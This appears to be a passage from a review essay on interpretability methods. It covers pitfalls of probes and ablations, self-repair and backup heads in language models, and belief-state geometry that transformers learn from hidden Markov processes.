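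*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) explains another check, the control task, which keeps the trained network but trains the probe on random labels. If the probe learns these nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy reflects its own flexibility more than the structure of the activations.

A probe can pass all these tests even if the network does not use the variable. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to remove or change the information about the variable and see whether later computation changes as expected.

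### Lesions that exaggerate and lesions that hide

A lesion experiment can make a part seem more important than it is. Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard discovered this by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. The researchers trained rats to press a lever in a particular rhythm. When they temporarily silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats could no longer do it. During one injection, Ölveczky damaged a rat's motor cortex and decided to destroy that region permanently. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

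*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) investigated the same discrepancy in zebra finches. The team targeted Nif, which sends signals to HVC, the area thought to generate the song's timing. After the team silenced Nif with the drug, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. In other birds, the team permanently destroyed Nif. These birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were almost normal from the start.

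Recordings from HVC explained the difference. Its activity fell sharply as soon as the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, and some of the first songs afterward were badly degraded. Over the next few days, both the song and HVC's activity recovered. The sudden loss of input had disrupted HVC's own function until HVC adjusted. Otchy and colleagues call such an input permissive, because the behaviour needs it at that moment but gets no essential information from it. An instructive input supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Silencing alone would have suggested that Nif was instructive for the adult song.

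Ablating part of a network resembles suddenly silencing part of a brain, because the weights normally stay fixed and later layers can't adjust. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) similarly argues that ablating a unit shows only what happens when it disappears from a network trained with it present. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising selectivity during training, which let the network adjust to having less of it.

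A less demanding check is to compare the ablation with a disturbance of the same size that is unrelated to what the ablated component computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* does this for blocks of layers in an image network, matching the position of the ablation as well as its size. If the unrelated disturbance does as much damage as the ablation, the damage is weak evidence about the block's function.

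Language models also show the opposite error, in which an ablation hides a part's importance. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer. They measured each head's direct effect, meaning how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token. They then replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text and compared two changes:

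self-repair = change in the model's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score, but the score falls by only 0.2 when the researcher ablates it. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the drop in score is less than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. Self-repair happens within a single pass through the network, unlike the birds' recovery.

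*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help supply the name. Removing them changed the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

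They ablated each candidate head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed. Ablating a backup has a larger effect in the second condition, while ablating an irrelevant head has little effect in either. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and this did not reveal the backups.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on. They varied the strength of an important signal, λ, from its normal value of 1 through 0 to −1, where it has the opposite meaning. They propose that a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

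contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. If γ is negative, the component already opposes the signal in the intact model, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. An ordinary ablation tests only one signal strength, so it makes this look like a backup switching on. A dormant backup wouldn't respond until the signal had fallen far enough.

On a task of judging statements true or false, 68 of the 81 components tested in four models had a reliable slope, and 52 of those counteracted the signal. Lines fitted to results at three strengths also predicted results at intermediate strengths fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components, although other smooth curves might fit as well. The evidence is weaker for GPT-2's name task, where seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the line. Under either explanation,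 a small effect from one ablation is poor evidence that a part is unimportant.

### Two circuits that explain the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1, so Y always equals X.

One researcher sets B to 0, finds that the output still equals X, and concludes that A is the circuit. Another sets A to 0, gets the same output, and concludes that the circuit is B. Both explanations fit the output perfectly, and so does one that includes both units. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

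The researchers can separate the explanations by switching a unit on when it would normally be off. With X = 0, they set A to 1 and then, in a separate run, set B to 1:

| Explanation | Y when nothing changes | Y when A is set to 1 | Y when B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 |

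Only the explanation with both units predicts every result. Brains have similar arrangements. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently losing one area causes only a passing deficit, but losing both causes a lasting one. The researcher knows which units to test in the toy network, but in a large model the alternative routes may operate only in some contexts, and finding interventions that separate them is still an open problem.

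Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If intervening on a part changes behaviour, the part is relevant, meaning that the behaviour depends on it under those conditions. The part's role is the operation it performs. Nif was relevant to singing on the day of the injection, and the transistors whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong were relevant to that game, but neither experiment identified a role.

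To test what a part of a model does, researchers have to state the operation they think it performs and predict what should change, where, and what should stay the same. For example, if a head in GPT-2 copies a name, giving it the activations from a sentence about Alice should raise the score of "Alice" without disturbing the grammar.

Hu and colleagues then ask how the roles fit together. They use the example of an experiment on mice preparing to move, in which activity in both halves of the brain predicts the movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Either half could therefore keep the plan and restore it to the other, which silencing only one half could not have shown. The last of the five principles is to look for what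 stays the same across conditions and separately trained networks, because a circuit's algorithm may persist while different heads carry it out.

### Choosing the analysis before seeing the answer

In 2009, Vul and colleagues criticised a practice in neuroscience called non-independent analysis, in which a researcher searches a brain scan for the places that correlate best with behaviour and then reports the strength of those correlations from the same data. The search favours places where noise happened to raise the correlation, so the reported figure is too high. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the places with one set of data and measuring them with another, which is simple in a network because new inputs are easy to generate. Ahmad and colleagues went further by choosing their candidate components from the weights alone, before they varied the signal.

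In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that research groups had reached different results when using the same brain-imaging dataset to answer the same question. Researchers can guard against this by committing to an analysis in advance, or by running every reasonable analysis and publishing the range of results. Ablation results can also depend on the researcher's choices, including which value replaces the original activation. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, while Rushing and Nanda found that setting a helpful head to zero could raise the score of the correct token. Researchers who try only one replacement value can't tell how much it affects their result.

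## Predicting internal structure before looking for it

Choosing an analysis in advance is easier when a theory predicts the result. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen, Riechers and colleagues used such a theory to calculate a shape that a transformer's activations should form, then trained the transformer and looked for the shape.

The theory is computational mechanics, the branch of physics that Shai had admired as a neuroscientist. It grew out of chaos theory and information theory, and it describes what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. The observer can treat two pasts as the same if they give the same probabilities for everything that might follow, but must distinguish between all other pasts.

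### From three hidden states to a fractal

Shai and colleagues generated their data with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. Their main example, Mess3, has three states, each matched with one of three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's matching token with probability 0.85 or each of the other two with probability 0.075.

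An ideal observer knows all these numbers but still has to work out which state the model is in. The observer's belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. When a token x arrives, the belief state b changes to

b′ = bT(x) / (bT(x)1)

Here b is a row of three probabilities. T(x) is the transition matrix for token x, whose entries give the probability of emitting x while moving from one state to another. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the three numbers in bT(x), and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For the letter A, the matrix is

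| T(A) | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| from state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| from state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

Before the first token, b = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is A, then bT(A) = (0.2833, 0.025, 0.025), whose entries add up to 0.3333. Dividing by this sum gives b′ = (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), so the observer is fairly confident of state 1. If B comes next, the same calculation with T(B) gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The order matters, because B followed by A gives (0.593, 0.355, 0.052).

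Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The update for each letter squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller triangle inside it. Since the same three squeezes apply at every step, the points settle into a fractal, a set made of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, each made of three smaller copies again. Riechers told Filan to expect a fractal whenever the current state and the next token together don't determine the next state. An ideal predictor of Mess3's data therefore needs infinitely many belief states, even though Mess3 needs only three states to generate that data.

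### What the transformer contained

The team trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, without showing it the hidden or belief states. They then recorded its residual stream, which held 64 numbers at each position, for every possible sequence of up to ten letters. To fit a linear probe, they used linear regression to look for a matrix W and a constant c such that b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the vector of activations and b is the belief state, a vector of three probabilities.

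The probe's output reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone. A probe fitted to 20 per cent of the data did about as well on the other 80 per cent. As a control task, the team shuffled the belief states among the sequences, and the probe's outputs then all fell at the centre of the triangle.

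In Mess3, the probe might have found only the three next-letter probabilities, which the model is trained to predict. Anyone who knows those probabilities can calculate the belief state, because the probability that the next letter is A is 0.11375 + 0.65875b₁, where b₁ is the probability of state 1, and the formulas for B and C have the same form.

A second process tests this explanation. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and repeats. Suppose an observer who knows where the cycle begins has just seen the first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer's belief state still depends on the first bit because it affects the third. A predictor that discarded the first bit would predict the second just as well but the third less accurately.

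The transformer represented such cases differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The whole geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers. Joining layers gives a probe more flexibility to fit the geometry, but the probe's error also fell as the model's predictions improved during training, which extra flexibility would not explain.

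The team had not expected the geometry to spread across layers, though the theory explains it in hindsight. The last layer only has to produce the next token, while earlier layers can still pass distinctions to later positions through attention. The theory also doesn't require a linear representation. Someone had already hand-built a transformer that solves this task perfectly without a linear representation, so the linear fit is a finding about what training produces.

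### What came from physics and what came from neuroscience

The belief states, the update rule and the argument that a perfect next-token predictor must carry information about the whole future all came from physics. Shai told Filan that neuroscientists in his area often described the cortex as a predictive model but treated inferring the current state as an afterthought. That inference can have a lot of structure, as it does in Mess3.

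The experimental style came from neuroscience. Shai explained that to study a capacity such as abstraction, neuroscientists look for the simplest version they can train a rat to perform, then examine the rat's brain during the task. For a transformer, a small hidden Markov model supplies the simple task. Fitting belief states to activations is ordinary neural decoding with a target taken from physics.

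Shai sketched a test of abstraction in a 2024 comment and described it more fully to Filan. A researcher would train a transformer on two processes with the same hidden structure but different vocabularies, one using A and B and the other X and Y. The model could learn to predict both perfectly without representing the structure they share. The researcher would then test it on sequences that were not in its training data, which mix the vocabularies but keep the structure. If it still predicted optimally, it would have learned the shared structure. Shai also predicts that the two belief geometries would then line up in the residual stream, whereas they might otherwise lie at right angles.

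The test appears to remain a proposal, and Simplex's later papers on attention and on processes with several parts don't run it. Anyone who runs it should measure both behaviour and geometry, because the two geometries might overlap in a small residual stream just for lack of room. Shai suspects that this crowding could itself lead to abstraction, and only the mixed sequences would show whether it had.

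### How attention changes the ideal update

The fractal maps the belief states but doesn't show how the network moves from one to the next. The 2024 paper left open whether the transformer had a circuit for updating beliefs. The ideal update is awkward for a transformer because each belief depends on the one before it, while attention takes in all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how one-layer transformers handle this mismatch on versions of Mess3.

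They found that attention replaces the chain of updates with a sum:

belief after attention = starting belief + one correction for each token so far

Each correction reflects what one token, taken alone, implies about the current state. It is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step further back the token is, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, and the trained model's attention weights fell off at about this rate, almost regardless of the token.

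The sum is approximate because it ignores how tokens combine. With the 2024 matrices, where x = 0.05, four As in a row push the "probability" of state 1 above 1. The MLP then stretches and compresses the result into something close to the ideal fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues did not fully work out the mathematics of this step, and their account of attention was less accurate for some settings of Mess3.

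The account explains why transformers with one head performed worse on processes where x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is negative for these processes, so a token's correction should switch direction with every step back. A single head can't produce this switching because attention weights can't be negative. Adding a second head solved the problem. The evidence for the mechanism would be weaker if it came only from a close fit in successful models.

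Longer training may not bring a transformer to the ideal arrangement. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) repeated the 2024 experiment with 16 transformers and ten times as many training steps. The probe's error fell smoothly as prediction improved, though this is only a correlation. In a single transformer trained for 100 million steps, the error started rising after 10 million steps and then began to level off. A transformer of fixed size can't represent the beliefs exactly, so it may learn a nearby arrangement that it can represent.

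### Keeping track of several processes

A belief state for Mess3 needs only two dimensions, because its three probabilities add up to 1. If N such processes run side by side, a joint belief state has a probability for every combination of their states and needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while separate belief states for each process need only 2N in total. In general, for processes with d₁, d₂, … states, a joint belief state needs (d₁ × d₂ × …) − 1 dimensions, and separate, or factored, belief states need (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + ….

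| Three-state processes | Joint dimensions | Factored dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

The factored version loses nothing if each token lets the observer update every process separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which version transformers learn. They combined five processes into one stream, with each of the 432 possible tokens standing for one combination of the five outputs. Nothing in the data marked the separate parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. The factored version predicts 10 by this measure, and the joint version predicts 135. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint version, but models with up to 480 dimensions gave similar results.

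The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so its beliefs about the five processes become linked, and keeping them separate loses information. The transformers still collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. When one token in five was random, they stayed near ten. With more noise, they later spread into extra dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. Transformers seem to tend to learn separate parts even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate, which would help researchers who want to study a model one part at a time.

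### Whether the model uses its belief states

Like any probe, these linear fits do not show that the model uses what they find. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the belief states directly. They trained a transformer on the actions of two simulated agents that respond to each other, and found its beliefs about each agent in a separate part of the residual stream. They then replaced its belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced.

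After the edit, the model's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way from their original values to those that follow from the new beliefs. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions. This is good causal evidence for that pair of agents, but the method did not work for every process tested.

Ehrlich and colleagues also found that hiding information can make prediction more complicated. In another experiment, an ideal observer who saw both agents' actions needed 8 dimensions, while one who saw only part of the record needed about 22. The trained transformers needed 16 dimensions on average with the full record and 27 without it. Text also leaves out most of what caused the writer to produce it, so the clean separation in the five-process experiment may not hold for language.

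### Looking for belief states in language models

Nobody knows the process that generates English, so nobody can calculate the belief states a language model should have. Shai told Filan that the smallest process able to generate the internet's text would have far more states than the largest model's residual stream has dimensions. A language model would therefore have to compress its beliefs, possibly by factoring them, but the theory does not yet predict how.

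In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, a project supported by Simplex, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states without knowing what they should look like. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Levinson took a list of 16,384 directions for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B, grouped related directions, and tested whether each group's activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Thirteen groups passed the first screening. Only three random groups passed, and Levinson kept them as null models.

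A triangle alone is weak evidence of a belief state, because directions that respond to different kinds of text can form one even if the model doesn't represent the relative likelihood of different possibilities. If the triangle represents a belief state, a point's position in it should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single direction can. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three null groups did.

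Three null groups are too few for a firm conclusion. If five passes were assigned at random among the 16 groups, all five would go to real groups about 29 per cent of the time. The test may also have been harder for the null groups to pass. Two of them contained 47 and 51 directions, while the largest real group contained 26, and a bigger group is more likely to include one direction that predicts well by itself.

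Levinson then pushed the model's activations towards each corner and checked whether the text changed as expected. The null groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, about the same as most of the real groups. The best real group scored 0.42 and seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. But its second-person corner was hard to recognise even in ordinary text, and the group lost its predictive advantage away from the corners. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

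*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) supplied the missing ground truth by adding a known process to the text. Jerpelea had a smaller Gemma model write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the current direction stayed active with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. This let Jerpelea calculate an ideal observer's belief about which direction was active, using the same kind of update as for Mess3. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the documents alone.

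A linear probe on this transformer recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for guessing. Most of that fit did not depend on learning the ring, because a control transformer, trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The difference of 0.08 is a better estimate than 0.49 of what the first transformer gained from learning which changes were likely. Consistent with this, the two transformers did equally well on the part of each document before the first change, where having learned the ring does not help.

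Jerpelea also asked whether the eight directions themselves lay on a ring inside the transformer. Averaging the activations for each direction produced a clear ring, but this was misleading because activations just after a change still carry traces of the previous direction. That direction is always a neighbour, so the traces alone can pull the averages into a ring. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the ring vanished from the two main dimensions of variation. A more targeted search found a ring that explained 38 per cent of the variation between the averages. The true order of the directions fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in the control transformers it ranked near the middle.

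This is good evidence that a transformer can learn a hidden process from text with much else in it. Jerpelea did not test whether the model uses what it learned, and planting a process in text cannot show that ordinary English contains one. Jerpelea proposes estimating how a variable such as syntax changes in a real training corpus, then predicting how an existing language model arranges it.
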